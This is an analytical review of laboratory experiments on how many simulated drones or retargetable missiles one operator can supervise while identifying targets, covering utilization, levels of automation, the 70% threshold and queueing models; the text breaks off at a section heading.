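# Experiments on how many drones one operator can supervise while identifying targets

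## How the experiments are set up and what they measure

Since about 2000, researchers have run laboratory experiments to find out how many drones one person can supervise while finding and identifying targets. The drones are simulated uncrewed aircraft or, in some studies, missiles that can change course in flight. The experiments had a practical motive, because the Predator and the Shadow, two drones that American forces used heavily at the time, each took a crew of two. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes a growing military effort to reverse that ratio, so that one operator supervises several aircraft.

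In supervisory control, the operator sets goals, monitors the vehicles and intervenes while automation flies them. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) divides this work into five roles, usually performed in this order: planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening when it goes wrong, and learning from the outcome. Operator capacity is the largest number of vehicles one person can supervise while performance stays above a stated standard. Published figures range from two to sixteen, and readers need to know what the participants were doing to interpret them.

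### A session from training to debrief

*Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre, 2004) clearly describes a fairly typical session. In it, 24 US Air Force Academy cadets worked at two monitors with a simulator called MIIIRO. The left monitor showed an overhead map of the terrain, the drones and their routes. The right one showed a queue of images the drones had taken.

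Each cadet had five tasks, in a fixed order of priority. The first was to respond to unidentified aircraft. When a red icon appeared on the map, the cadet clicked on it and typed a code word. The second was to review route changes. The computer proposed a new route for one of the drones, and the cadet was to accept it unless it ran through a threat ring or crossed another drone's route. The third was to work through a queue of images, marking the enemy tanks in each one or rejecting it if it contained none. The fourth simulated a short checklist. When a light above the map turned from green to yellow, the cadet had ten seconds to click on it and copy out a string of numbers. The fifth was to keep count of the military symbols on the map for a memory test afterwards.

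Before the trials, the cadets read an explanation, learned each task and practiced until they could do all of them perfectly. They then completed two eight-minute trials, one with three drones and one with five. After each trial, they wrote down how many symbols of each type they had seen, rated their own awareness and performance and the difficulty of the task, and filled in a workload scale.

Other laboratories replace the warning light with a chat window, through which the experimenter sends questions as a commander might. Answering them is a secondary task, a lower-priority job that shows how much attention the operator has to spare. In *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) prefer secondary tasks like this one, which are already part of the operator's duties, because an artificial task, such as tapping a foot at a steady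 rate, can disrupt the work the experimenter wants to measure.

Every cadet flew with both three and five drones, so the comparison between those numbers is within-subject. Each cadet's results are compared with his or her own, so a generally quick cadet does not skew the comparison. But people learn and tire between trials, so Nelson and colleagues balanced the order of the two conditions to limit these effects. They also compared two sets of map symbols, using a between-subject design in which one group saw standard military symbols and the other saw more pictorial ones. Practice with one set then cannot affect performance with the other. But differences between the people in the two groups add noise, so it usually takes more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

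### What counts as identifying a target

The term "target identification" can refer to any of four steps. Detecting an object means noticing that something is in the image. Classifying it means deciding what kind of thing it is, for instance a tank rather than a truck, or an enemy tank rather than a friendly one. Identifying it as a permitted target means deciding that the mission's orders allow the operator to attack it. Assigning a weapon means choosing which aircraft or missile to send against it.

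Experiments differ in which of these they test. The cadets' image queue combined detection and classification, since they had to find the tanks and then pick out the enemy ones. Ortiz and Langbort's *On Multi-UAV Scheduling for Human Operator Target Identification* addresses a scheduling problem in which the operator only classifies. Software chooses which of several drones' video feeds to show, and the operator sorts the targets that appear into friends and foes. One version of RESCHU, a simulator from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds a decision about whether to attack. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the operator judges from a picture whether a contact is friend or foe, and may assign a vehicle to attack it only after judging it an enemy. A missile experiment that Chen and colleagues summarize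 tested assignment by having participants choose which of several missiles to redirect toward a target.

Task names can also be misleading. The cadets' top-priority task was called "identifying unidentified aircraft", but they only had to click and type a code word, without judging what the aircraft was.

These differences affect how many drones one operator can supervise. Searching a cluttered image for a tank can take much longer than choosing a missile from a list, and operators make different kinds of errors in the two tasks. An operator who can manage twelve assignments may therefore not be able to manage twelve video feeds.

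### Control loops and levels of automation

Cummings and colleagues describe drone control as three nested loops. The innermost is flying, which means keeping the aircraft stable from moment to moment. The middle loop is navigation, which covers reaching waypoints, arriving on time and staying out of threat areas and no-fly zones. The outermost is mission and sensor management, in which someone looks at what the cameras send back and decides how to respond. Operators also have a fourth, intermittent task of checking that the aircraft's systems are healthy, which they tend to neglect when busy.

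Failures in this arrangement spread outward. A stalled drone cannot keep to its route, and a drone off its route photographs the wrong field. An operator who flies by hand therefore has to put flying first and can give the route and the pictures only the attention left over. A second hand-flown drone would add another task that cannot wait. An autopilot removes the work of flying, and automated navigation removes most of the work of keeping to the route. Each further drone then adds an occasional decision or an image to inspect, and one person can handle these one at a time.

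To compare studies, Cummings and colleagues needed a common scale for how much the software does. They took the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978 and merged some of them:

| Level | The computer's part | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses |
| 3 | Offers a selection of options | Chooses |
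| 4–5 | Suggests one option and carries it out after approval | Approves or refuses (management by consent) |
| 6 | Suggests one option and carries it out when a time limit expires | Can veto before the limit (management by exception) |
| 7–10 | Decides and acts alone | Has no part in the decision |

A single system can use different levels of autonomy for different tasks. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005), for example, defines separate levels for allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control.

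Every study in the comparison automated the flying loop, usually without discussion. Operators who did either the navigation or the mission work unaided could supervise at most one or two vehicles. With some automated help in both loops, they could supervise at most four or five. In all the studies that reached eight to twelve, one of them with air traffic controllers, software handled navigation and either acted unless someone vetoed the action or acted without prompting anyone first.

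The argument from the loops would predict this result, but the result is weak evidence for it. Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterward to experiments that had been run for other purposes, and the tasks varied along with the automation. The two studies with the most uncrewed vehicles used fast, one-way munitions, which leave little time or fuel for human involvement beyond choosing a target. This limited involvement must account for some of their higher vehicle counts.

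The cadets' route changes are an example of management by consent, in which the computer proposed a route and the cadet accepted or rejected it. This keeps the operator involved in every decision, but each proposal adds a task, so the number of approvals needed tends to grow with the number of vehicles.

Management by exception removes that demand. The US Army's Patriot air-defense missile system was working in this mode during the Iraq war when it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Its operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, which left them very little time to discover a mistake. Cummings and colleagues treat the case as an instance of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's recommendation without checking it. They also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong and that the operators lacked training, so the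 veto rule was hardly the only cause.

### The measures

Utilization, or percent busy time, is the share of mission time in which the operator is busy with a task:

utilization = busy time ÷ mission time

An operator who is busy for six minutes of an eight-minute trial has a utilization of 75%. Experimenters usually measure busy time from a log of clicks and keystrokes, but as Pina and colleagues point out, attention does not always lead to an immediate action. An operator who studies the map for a minute and decides that no action is needed may be counted as idle. Two laboratories with different rules for counting monitoring can therefore report different utilization for the same behavior.

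Task load is the work that a mission demands per unit of time, such as images to classify per minute, and the experimenter controls it. Workload is the effort that the operator experiences, and it can differ a good deal between two people under the same task load. Experimenters usually measure workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that combines six ratings (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration) into one score. It is inexpensive and does not interrupt the task, but Pina and colleagues have doubts about it because some people cannot tell "effort" from "demand", and nobody knows whether a rating given after the trial reflects the average workload or the worst moment. Physiological signals such as heart rate variability, pupil diameter and brain activity can be recorded continuously, but most of them also respond to stress and alertness, and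 an experimenter can rarely separate the causes.

Accuracy needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of real targets that the operator reports as targets, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that he or she wrongly reports as targets. A hit rate alone is nearly worthless, because an operator who calls everything a target scores 100%. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

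d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. An operator who reports 84% of targets and 16% of non-targets has a d′ of about 2. So does one who reports 93% of targets and 31% of non-targets. The second is more willing to say "target" and no better at telling the two apart. A d′ of zero means that the operator cannot distinguish them at all. (With a hit rate of exactly 100% or a false alarm rate of exactly zero the formula gives infinity, and in short trials with few targets the analyst has to apply a correction.)

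Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Experimenters test it by asking the operator questions, called probes. In the freeze method, they stop the simulation at random moments, blank the screens and ask, for example, where each drone is. This tests directly what the operator knows, but it interrupts the mission. In the real-time method, they ask the question while the mission continues and the screens stay on, and measure how long the operator takes to answer. An operator who has the answer in mind responds at once, and one who knows where to look takes a little longer. Pina and colleagues note that busy people also answer slowly, so the response time may reflect workload as well as awareness. Questions sent through a chat window have the same weakness.

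MIIIRO recorded over 70 measures of performance, of which Nelson and colleagues analyzed four. With so many measures, "performance declined" means little until the reader knows which one declined. Operator capacity likewise depends on what counts as acceptable performance. In the studies that Cummings and colleagues reviewed, experts generally judged this by observation, which may be sound for one experiment but does not carry over to another.

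### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. Suppose that each drone sends one image every 120 seconds and that the operator needs 20 seconds to classify an image. Each drone then takes up 20/120, or one sixth, of the operator's time, and with n drones

utilization = n × 20/120 = n/6

Utilization is 67% with four drones and 83% with five, so at the fifth drone it passes 70%, the level above which some researchers expect performance to fall. With six drones, the operator is busy all the time. If each image takes 10 seconds, because the images are simpler or software marks the likely targets, utilization becomes n/12. It is then 67% with eight drones and 75% with nine, so it passes 70% at the ninth drone.

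With the same operator and drones, halving the time per image raised the limit from four drones to eight, so a capacity figure means little unless the task is described with it.

Work unrelated to the number of drones also lowers the limit. Answering one chat question a minute, at six seconds each, raises utilization by ten percentage points regardless of fleet size. The operator with 20-second images then passes 70% at the fourth drone, and the one with 10-second images at the eighth. These figures are optimistic because they are averages. Images that arrive together have to wait, and some will wait even when the operator is idle for a third of the mission.

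## The Tomahawk retargeting experiment and the seventy percent threshold

The claim that operators do worse once they are busy more than about 70% of the time gets much of its credibility from one missile experiment. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets while handling secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three objective performance measures and were less aware of the situation. In their 2007 article, Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70% utilization was a valid threshold for predicting a significant drop in performance. They suggested that the threshold might also apply to other systems and help planners decide how many operators to employ.

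The participants decided which missile to send to each target. Someone else had already chosen the targets, and the participants did not search for them or classify images. The experiment tested only weapon assignment, the last of the four steps that "target identification" can cover.

### The retargeting task

Crews set the target of earlier Tomahawks before launch and could not change it afterwards. The Navy's new version, the Tactical Tomahawk, could receive new coordinates in flight. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes a simulation of retargeting these missiles with 42 Navy participants, almost certainly the same people.

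Participants worked at two screens. The right one showed a map of the missiles and targets, with a time bar for comparing the missiles' launch times, impact times and remaining fuel. The left one showed a decision matrix, a table of the missiles that could still change course and the options open to each. When an urgent target came up, participants picked a missile for it, following rules of engagement and orders from superiors.

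The left screen also had a chat window. Some messages were background information and some were status reports from the missiles. The most important ones asked the participant to do something or to answer a question, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed, or which missile could reach a certain target soonest. The experimenters measured workload by how long a participant took to reply, and situation awareness by whether the reply was correct. Questions arrived both in quiet stretches and during retargeting. The experimenters told and reminded participants to put retargeting first and chat last.

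All of this belongs to the outermost of the three control loops. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* accordingly reports that participants could manage up to twelve missiles "given significant missile autonomy".

### Performance at 8, 12 and 16 missiles

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, plot participants' overall performance at two tempos, with a new target every four minutes or every two. At both tempos, participants performed worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12.

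The chart also shows 14, 13 and 14 participants at 8, 12 and 16 missiles in the slow condition, and the same numbers in the fast one. That makes 82 results from 42 people, so each person evidently worked at both tempos but with only one number of missiles. The comparison between missile counts is therefore between-subject, with about 14 people in each group. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least around 1.1 standard deviations, which is large. The drop at 16 missiles was big enough to show up anyway, but the absence of a clear drop between 8 and 12 is weaker evidence, because a comparison of groups this small could easily miss a moderate one.

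Because the experiment tested only three missile counts, it cannot locate the limit precisely. Participants coped with 12 missiles and did badly with 16, so performance could have begun to fail at any number from 13 to 16.

Cummings and colleagues present the result as an illustration of the Yerkes-Dodson law, an old generalization in psychology that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal and worse at either extreme. The missile data show performance falling at the high end but not at the low end, since the participants with 8 missiles were not the ones who performed poorly.

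The evidence on situation awareness is less consistent. Both the 2007 article and the chapter report that it fell at 16 missiles, but Cummings reported in 2004 that it did not differ significantly between workload levels. Missile count could have affected awareness while tempo did not, if "workload" meant tempo, and the chart does label its slow and fast conditions as low and high workload. At the time, though, Cummings thought that the questions might be too insensitive to detect changes, or that the chat window might itself have made some participants lose track of the situation.

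She had reason to suspect the chat window because many participants fixated on it and answered every question before attending to an urgent retargeting, despite their instructions. She labeled participants "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after notice of a retargeting, and compared this with a score based on the speed and accuracy of their decisions. Chatty participants scored lower (r = −0.292, p = 0.008). The effect remained in a regression that included the experiment's other main variables.

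That is a modest correlation, accounting for about 9% of the variation in scores, and the p-value overstates the evidence for it. The p-value corresponds to 82 observations, again two sessions from each of 41 people. Two sessions by the same person are not independent, and with 41 observations the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.06. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory, which seems right. Still, the behavior was common enough for her to notice it during the sessions, so the missile counts from this experiment come from people who were also dealing with a distracting chat window.

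### The comparison with air traffic controllers

Cummings and Guerlain supported their result with a comparison from air traffic control, where controllers managing 17 aircraft had shown a similar decline relative to controllers managing 10 or 11. The resemblance is loose because neither comparison includes the numbers in between. If the limit is somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles for Tomahawk operators and between 11 and 17 aircraft for controllers, the two limits might be the same or might differ by several vehicles.

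The controllers' work was different too. *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* (2010), a Defense Intelligence Agency review that draws on both fields to ask how many spacecraft one astronaut could pilot, identifies the comparison as being with free flight. Under free flight, pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, while the controller watches for conflicts. Galster et al. (2001) studied controllers doing this in *Air traffic controller performance and workload under mature free flight*, which may well be the source of the figures.

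A controller looking for conflicts has to consider aircraft in pairs. Eleven aircraft make 55 pairs and 17 make 136, so about 50% more traffic more than doubles the number of possible conflicts, although controllers do not check every pair because most aircraft are nowhere near each other. The Defense Intelligence Agency points out that the missiles hardly interacted. Each additional missile added one row to consider when a target came up. There is no obvious reason why these two kinds of work should become too much at the same number of vehicles, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

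However, the same review describes a 1996 experiment by Brookings in which eight Air Force controllers handled 6, 12 and 18 simulated aircraft, and their performance showed no trend with the amount of traffic. Performance did fall when the experimenters kept the number at 12 but made the traffic more complex, for example by mixing more types of aircraft or having pilots miss instructions. The controllers had practiced for about six hours, until they could complete every scenario without a crash, which may have helped them handle the heavier traffic. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that people generally start to fail at around 16 vehicles.

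That idea has nevertheless spread. Cummings and colleagues write that performance declines "beyond 16 aircraft (as with the missiles)", although the missile operators were already doing badly at 16. The Defense Intelligence Agency gives 16 as the cognitive limit for "simple destination selection", which is a fair description of retargeting. This figure probably comes from the missile experiment. If so, the agency's review has reported the number at which operators failed as the number they can manage. The figure of twelve in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* fits the same data better.

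### How the experimenters counted busy time

The 70% figure attracted interest because a limit on the number of vehicles applies only to the task tested. If performance always fell at the same utilization, a designer could measure how long each job takes, work out the utilization for any number of vehicles, and find the limit without a new experiment.

This depends on everyone counting busy time the same way. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the missile experimenters assumed that an operator can make changes to only one missile at a time. They divided the time spent making changes by the total time, so waiting and monitoring did not count as busy.

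Cummings and colleagues report that the time participants spent engaged in tasks "reached saturation" at 16 missiles, even though 30% of their time was not recorded as work. Unrecorded monitoring may explain this. If participants spent a good part of that 30% watching the missiles, and perhaps reading chat, they may have had almost no time to spare. On this reading, 70% is roughly the point at which recorded work and unrecorded monitoring together fill the session. The drop would then come at a higher percentage if a laboratory counted monitoring as work, or if the task needed less monitoring.

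The tempo results raise a further difficulty. In the earlier worked example, every additional drone sent more images, so utilization rose in proportion to the number of drones. Here, the experimenters set the rate at which targets appeared, and it was the same for 8 missiles as for 16. More missiles could still make the participants busier, because each decision involved more candidates and more missiles sent status reports. But doubling the tempo should also have made them much busier. If each target took 84 seconds, for instance, retargeting would take up 35% of their time at the slow tempo and 70% at the fast one.

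If utilization alone determined performance, the faster tempo should have lowered the number of missiles that people could handle. In the published results, performance dropped at 16 missiles at both tempos. The limit may have moved, say from 16 to 13, but testing only 8, 12 and 16 missiles could not reveal it. Alternatively, keeping track of many missiles may be difficult in itself, however busy the operator is. The 70% threshold would then describe this experiment reasonably well without being the cause of the decline.

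### Where the seventy percent came from

The seventy percent threshold is older than the Tomahawk experiment, and the Defense Intelligence Agency traces it to work in systems engineering and queueing theory. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) describes a 1978 study of air traffic control by Schmidt. Schmidt treated the controller as a server, like a clerk at a counter, and the jobs that aircraft generate as the customers. He used simulations to measure how long the jobs took, then compared the time they required with the time available. The average delay before the controller got to a job rose rapidly as utilization went from 65% to 75%.

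Schmidt's outcome was delay, while Cummings and Guerlain's were performance scores and situation awareness. These are related because late decisions are often bad, but a delay does no harm when the task can wait. Schmidt also sought a maximum allowable workload for controllers, which depends partly on how much delay air traffic managers will accept.

Lee and colleagues call the 70% finding robust, citing Schmidt, the missile experiment and a later drone study by Cummings's group. These are only three studies, and two come from the same researchers. The missile experiment also had little power to distinguish 70% from nearby values. It had six conditions (three missile counts at two tempos), and any threshold between the highest utilization at which people coped and the lowest at which they failed would have fitted equally well. The experiment supports 70% mainly in that its data were compatible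 with a figure already in the literature.

### What a simple queue predicts

Queueing theory makes it possible to check whether anything special should happen at 70%. Take the simplest model, with one operator who deals with jobs in the order they arrive. Jobs arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per minute. Each takes s minutes on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution, so that most jobs are short and a few are long. Utilization is then

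U = λ × s

Let P(n) be the share of the time during which there are n jobs in the system, including the one in hand. Over a long session, the number of jobs must go up from n to n+1 as often as it comes back down. It goes up at the rate λP(n) and comes down at the rate P(n+1)/s. Setting these equal gives P(n+1) = U × P(n), so each additional job is less likely than the last by a factor of U. Since the shares have to add up to one,

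P(n) = (1 − U) × Uⁿ

and the average number of jobs in the system is U/(1 − U). A new job finds this many ahead of it on average, and each of them needs s more minutes. (With exponential times this is true even of the job in hand, however long the operator has already spent on it.) The mean wait before the operator starts on a new job is therefore

mean wait = s × U/(1 − U)

In the same model, the chance that a job waits longer than time t is U × e^(−(1−U)t/s), where s is the average service time. The table shows both results, with waits in multiples of s.

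| Utilization | Mean wait | Jobs that wait more than 2 service times | Jobs that wait more than 10 service times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 1% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 38% | 3% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 54% | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 74% | 33% |

In the formula, delay rises smoothly and at an increasing rate as utilization grows, with no special change at 70%. The mean wait increases from 1.9 to 3 service times between 65% and 75%, the range Schmidt picked out, and from 3 to 5.7 between 75% and 85%.

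Utilization has a threshold only once someone decides how much delay is acceptable. Suppose that at most one job in ten may start late. If a job counts as late after waiting two service times, utilization has to stay below about 36%. The limit rises to 63% if jobs can wait five service times, and to 79% if they can wait ten. An operator who needs 30 seconds to redirect a missile can therefore be much busier if the missile has five minutes to spare than if it has one. A limit of 70% is about right for jobs with moderately generous deadlines, which may be why it has seemed to work in several settings.

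The mean wait also depends on how much job times vary. If every job takes the same time, the wait is half as long and reaches 2.3 service times only at about 82% utilization.

The order in which the operator takes the jobs can matter even more, so the chat fixation can delay retargeting. Suppose, for example, that retargeting takes up 30% of an operator's time and chat 40%, with jobs of the same average length. If the operator always handles a waiting retargeting before a waiting message, retargetings wait one service time on average. If the operator always handles messages first, retargetings wait 3.9 service times. Utilization is 70% in both cases, so a commander who knew only that figure could not tell an operator who was doing the job well from one who was getting to missiles too late to retarget them.

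A threshold could still exist in people. The queue model assumes that the operator works at the same speed however many jobs are waiting, but real operators do not. Cummings cites experiments by Gopher and colleagues in which people became slower and less accurate when they switched between tasks, and performed worse even when they only considered switching. More waiting jobs mean more switching, which makes each job take longer and adds to the queue. The Defense Intelligence Agency also describes a standard account in which operators respond to rising demand with more effort, and so maintain their performance until they can't try any harder. Performance would then stay flat before declining, roughly as it did in the missile experiment. But the point at which it started to decline would depend on the person, the training and the task, so there would be no particular reason to expect it at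 70% every time.

Average utilization also doesn't show how work is spread over a session. Lee and colleagues note that 14 minutes of work followed by a 6-minute break gives the same 70% as two rounds of 7 minutes' work and 3 minutes' rest. When they tested 28 students on a simplified air traffic task, errors rose roughly linearly with utilization.

### The student experiment

Another experiment with the same three missile counts did not support the earlier result. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, had 42 University of Virginia students supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with or without the decision matrix. They wanted to test whether the matrix helped and to validate earlier findings about how the number of missiles affects performance. The matrix helped, but the results "failed to verify previous missile loading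 estimates".

Work with the Navy participants was already well under way by the time of the 2004 student study, although the journal article that the study appears to contradict came out only in 2007. In October 2003, Cummings and Guerlain wrote about the design of decision aids for retargeting in *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*. Jones and Guerlain presented the student results in April 2004. Cummings's analysis of the chat window, with its 42 Navy participants, came out later that year, and Cummings and colleagues cite the decline at 16 missiles as a result from 2004. The "previous estimates" that the students' results failed to verify therefore probably came from the Navy experiment or from work leading up to it. Guerlain was an author of both studies, so the student study was a check by a member of the original team.

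Experience explains little of the difference between the two groups. Experienced people would normally hold up better under load, but it was the Navy participants whose performance fell. They were also unlikely to be experts at this task. Cummings and Guerlain called the design problem a conundrum because retargeting was so new that it had no established users to learn from. Navy personnel did know chat, which was already common on their ships. They may have been more inclined than students to treat a message from a superior as urgent, which would have taken up time just when they had the most missiles to manage. This is speculation, though it fits the chat fixation.

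Low statistical power is a more ordinary explanation and probably a better one. If each student worked with one missile count and one version of the display, each combination had only seven students. Differences between people with and without the matrix would then have added to the noise unless the analysis accounted for them. A real decline at 16 missiles could easily have failed to reach significance. Small groups also make the Navy result a little less secure, because effects that reach significance in small groups tend to be overestimated.

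The matrix may also have affected how many missiles an operator could handle. The time an operator needs per decision depends on how clearly the display sets out the options, and in the queueing model a shorter service time lowers both utilization and delay. A loading estimate from one display may therefore not hold for another. Students with the matrix might have managed 16 missiles while students without it struggled with 12, in which case pooling the two groups would make any common limit harder to detect.

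A failure to verify could also mean that the students did equally well at all three missile counts, that they declined at 12, or that they declined at 16 by too little to count as verification. The first result would be a serious problem for the Navy estimate, while the last would hardly affect it. Together, the two experiments make it reasonable to think that some operators with this kind of display and a busy chat window do worse with 16 missiles than with 12. They do not establish a limit for operators in general, and they provide no evidence about how many drones a person could supervise while also examining the imagery.

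## Early simulator studies with one to eight drones

Between 2002 and 2006, several laboratories varied the number of drones while operators also searched the imagery for targets. Their results are hard to compare because the operators had different tasks. In one experiment, pilots who had to steer two drones and watch the ground passing below missed more than half of the hidden targets. Operators in another experiment managed eight drones, but people with larger fleets mostly checked what the software had done and looked at images when they arrived.

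### Manual control, consent and exception

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published an experiment that varied the number of drones and the role of the software. Twelve participants searched for targets with one, two and four simulated drones. They used manual control, management by consent (the software waits for approval) and management by exception (the software acts unless the operator vetoes the action). Each participant worked with all nine combinations of fleet size and automation level.

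The researchers also planted mistakes in the software's advice to one group of participants, so that it was correct 95% of the time. The other group received advice that was always correct. Neither group knew how reliable its advice was.

Management by consent produced clearly better performance than manual control or management by exception, but participants' ratings did not consistently favor it. The effect of automation level on rated workload, situation awareness and trust depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice. Participants could also view the scene in three dimensions throughout, but they did so only when they had little else to do.

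Consent probably has the advantage because it saves work without letting the software act before the operator approves. An operator controlling four drones manually has to work out every decision from the beginning, and checking a proposal is usually quicker than producing one. Management by exception saves even more work, but the operator has to check each proposal before its time runs out. If two drones need attention at once, one proposal may go through unread. Under consent, that proposal would be delayed until the operator could check it.

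This matters most when the advice is sometimes wrong. But the participants did not know how reliable the advice was, so even those who received perfect advice had reason to check it, and the deadline could have put them under pressure too.

Ruff and colleagues measured how often participants caught the wrong advice, but their design allows only a rough estimate. If the groups were equal, only six people received wrong advice. At an error rate of 5%, a session with 20 proposals contains one mistake on average, so a participant's score for that session would usually be 0% or 100%. Later experiments on unreliable aids included more errors. In one, a fault-diagnosis task that Chen and colleagues describe, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the software.

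Chen and colleagues cite the 2002 experiment for the general claim that people can supervise fewer vehicles when they have to do more by hand. The experiment supports this for up to four drones. Nobody supervised more than four, so it could not show how many more drones a person might manage under consent.

### From two drones to five on the MIIIRO simulator

Draper and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory continued the work on MIIIRO, the simulator with a map on one screen and a queue of images on the other. In 2003 they compared two drones with four. According to Nelson and colleagues, the number of drones made no significant difference by itself but did in combination with other variables, so four drones were harder than two only under some conditions. Draper and colleagues suggested testing three and five drones next, and Nelson and colleagues did so with their 24 Air Force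 Academy cadets.

| Measure | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks correctly marked | 92% | 92% |
| Checklist tasks completed | 91% | 71% |
| Time to deal with a route change | 6.1 s | 7.7 s |
| Time to deal with an unidentified aircraft | 8.5 s | 11.9 s |
| Workload rating | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Rating of own situation awareness | 5.7 | 4.5 |

There was no difference for tanks, but all the other differences are statistically significant. The workload ratings come from a modified Cooper-Harper scale, a ten-point scale that test pilots originally used to judge how hard an aircraft is to handle. The cadets also found the task more difficult with five drones and thought they had performed worse.

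The result for tanks is a hit rate, so without the false alarm rate we cannot tell whether the cadets became more willing to call a tank an enemy. It is also unclear whether the percentage counts tanks in images still in the queue when the trial ended. If it doesn't, a backlog would not lower it.

It makes sense that accuracy held up while other things got worse. A still image stays on the screen until the operator has finished with it, so a busy cadet could start late and still examine it properly. The checklist light allowed only ten seconds, so a cadet who spent them on an image missed the checklist task, which ranked fourth in priority, behind the images.

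Priority does not explain all the results. The cadets took 40% longer to deal with unidentified aircraft when they had five drones, even though these aircraft were their first priority. They may have wanted to finish what they were doing before turning to the red icon, or taken longer to notice it on a busier map. Five drones could be acceptable if the only goal is finding tanks, but three might be better if the operator must respond quickly to intruders.

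In the experiment by Nelson and colleagues, cadets who saw standard military symbols remembered them better than cadets who saw pictorial ones. They made an average of 0.8 errors with three drones and 2.4 with five, against 1.2 and 2.9 for the pictorial symbols. The researchers had expected the pictorial symbols to be easier to remember because they resemble the things they stand for. They suspected that the military symbols did better because of contrast. These were solid green blocks that stood out from the map, while the outlines of the pictorial symbols were hard to see against its clutter. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether resemblance helps memory. In both groups, errors at least doubled when the number of drones rose from three to five, but remembering the symbols was the cadets' lowest priority and the easiest task to give up.

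The two MIIIRO studies had different participants and no fleet size in common, so their results cannot be combined to show that performance is maintained with up to four drones and fails with five. The cadets with three drones might have done better still with two. The academy study also took place in a quiet room and involved no emergencies. Nelson and colleagues thought that a fire on board or a missile hit might change the results enough to justify limiting each supervisor to two or three drones.

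### Pilots who had to steer

The drones in the MIIIRO studies followed their routes by themselves, but researchers at the University of Illinois gave their participants more to do. At the time, the US Army used a team of four for its Hunter and Shadow drones, including one person to fly the aircraft and another to work the camera and find targets. It planned to merge these two jobs and eventually have one person do both for several drones. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) tested whether one pilot could do both jobs with two drones in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*. Dixon, Wickens and Chang published the experiment in a journal in 2005.

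The participants were 36 aviation students, all with at least a private pilot's license. (The 2003 abstract gives 24, but the statistical tests fit three groups of 12.) Each flew one mission with a single drone and one with two. Every drone had its own monitor, joystick and keypad, and the monitors were far enough apart that pilots usually had to turn their heads to look from one to the other.

A mission had ten legs, each taking five to eight minutes. At the start of a leg, a message gave the coordinates of a building and a question about it, such as how many tanks stood nearby. The message disappeared after 15 seconds, but the pilot could call it up again. The pilot turned the drone onto the right heading, flew it to the building, set it circling, zoomed in and answered the question.

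On each leg, the pilot watched the view from the drone for one camouflaged bunker, which was hard to see without looking straight at it. A pilot who spotted it had to circle, zoom in and report what weapons stood around it and on which side. The pilot also monitored four gauges showing the state of the drone's systems. When one drifted into the red, the pilot had about 30 seconds to notice before it reset. A pilot who noticed in time identified the failed system and typed in the drone's position.

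The three groups had different amounts of help. The baseline group steered by hand and read everything from the screen. The sound group also steered by hand but heard the messages and an alarm for each failure. The autopilot group typed in the coordinates and left the steering to the software.

| Measure | Baseline: one drone | Baseline: two | Sound: one | Sound: two | Autopilot: one | Autopilot: two |
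|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found | 57% | 40% | 45% | 28% | 92% | 79% |
| Time to report on a bunker | 18.8 s | 22.3 s | 19.9 s | 21.0 s | 18.9 s | 17.4 s |
| Accuracy of bunker reports | 79% | 77% | 75% | 71% | 89% | 90% |
| Failures noticed | 85% | 73% | 92% | 98% | 93% | 83% |
| Time to notice a failure | 7.2 s | 10.9 s | 3.6 s | 3.9 s | 8.3 s | 11.2 s |

Adding a second drone reduced the share of bunkers found by 13 to 17 percentage points in every group. With two drones, pilots were more often looking elsewhere when a bunker went by. Once they had found a bunker, they reported on it about as accurately as they did with one drone. They also flew just as close to the route and answered the questions about the buildings about as well.

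Wickens and colleagues ran many one-tailed tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the smaller effects are uncertain. For instance, the drop in failures noticed was significant in the autopilot group but not in the baseline group, where it was slightly larger. The drop in bunkers found is much more certain (p < 0.001).

### What steering cost

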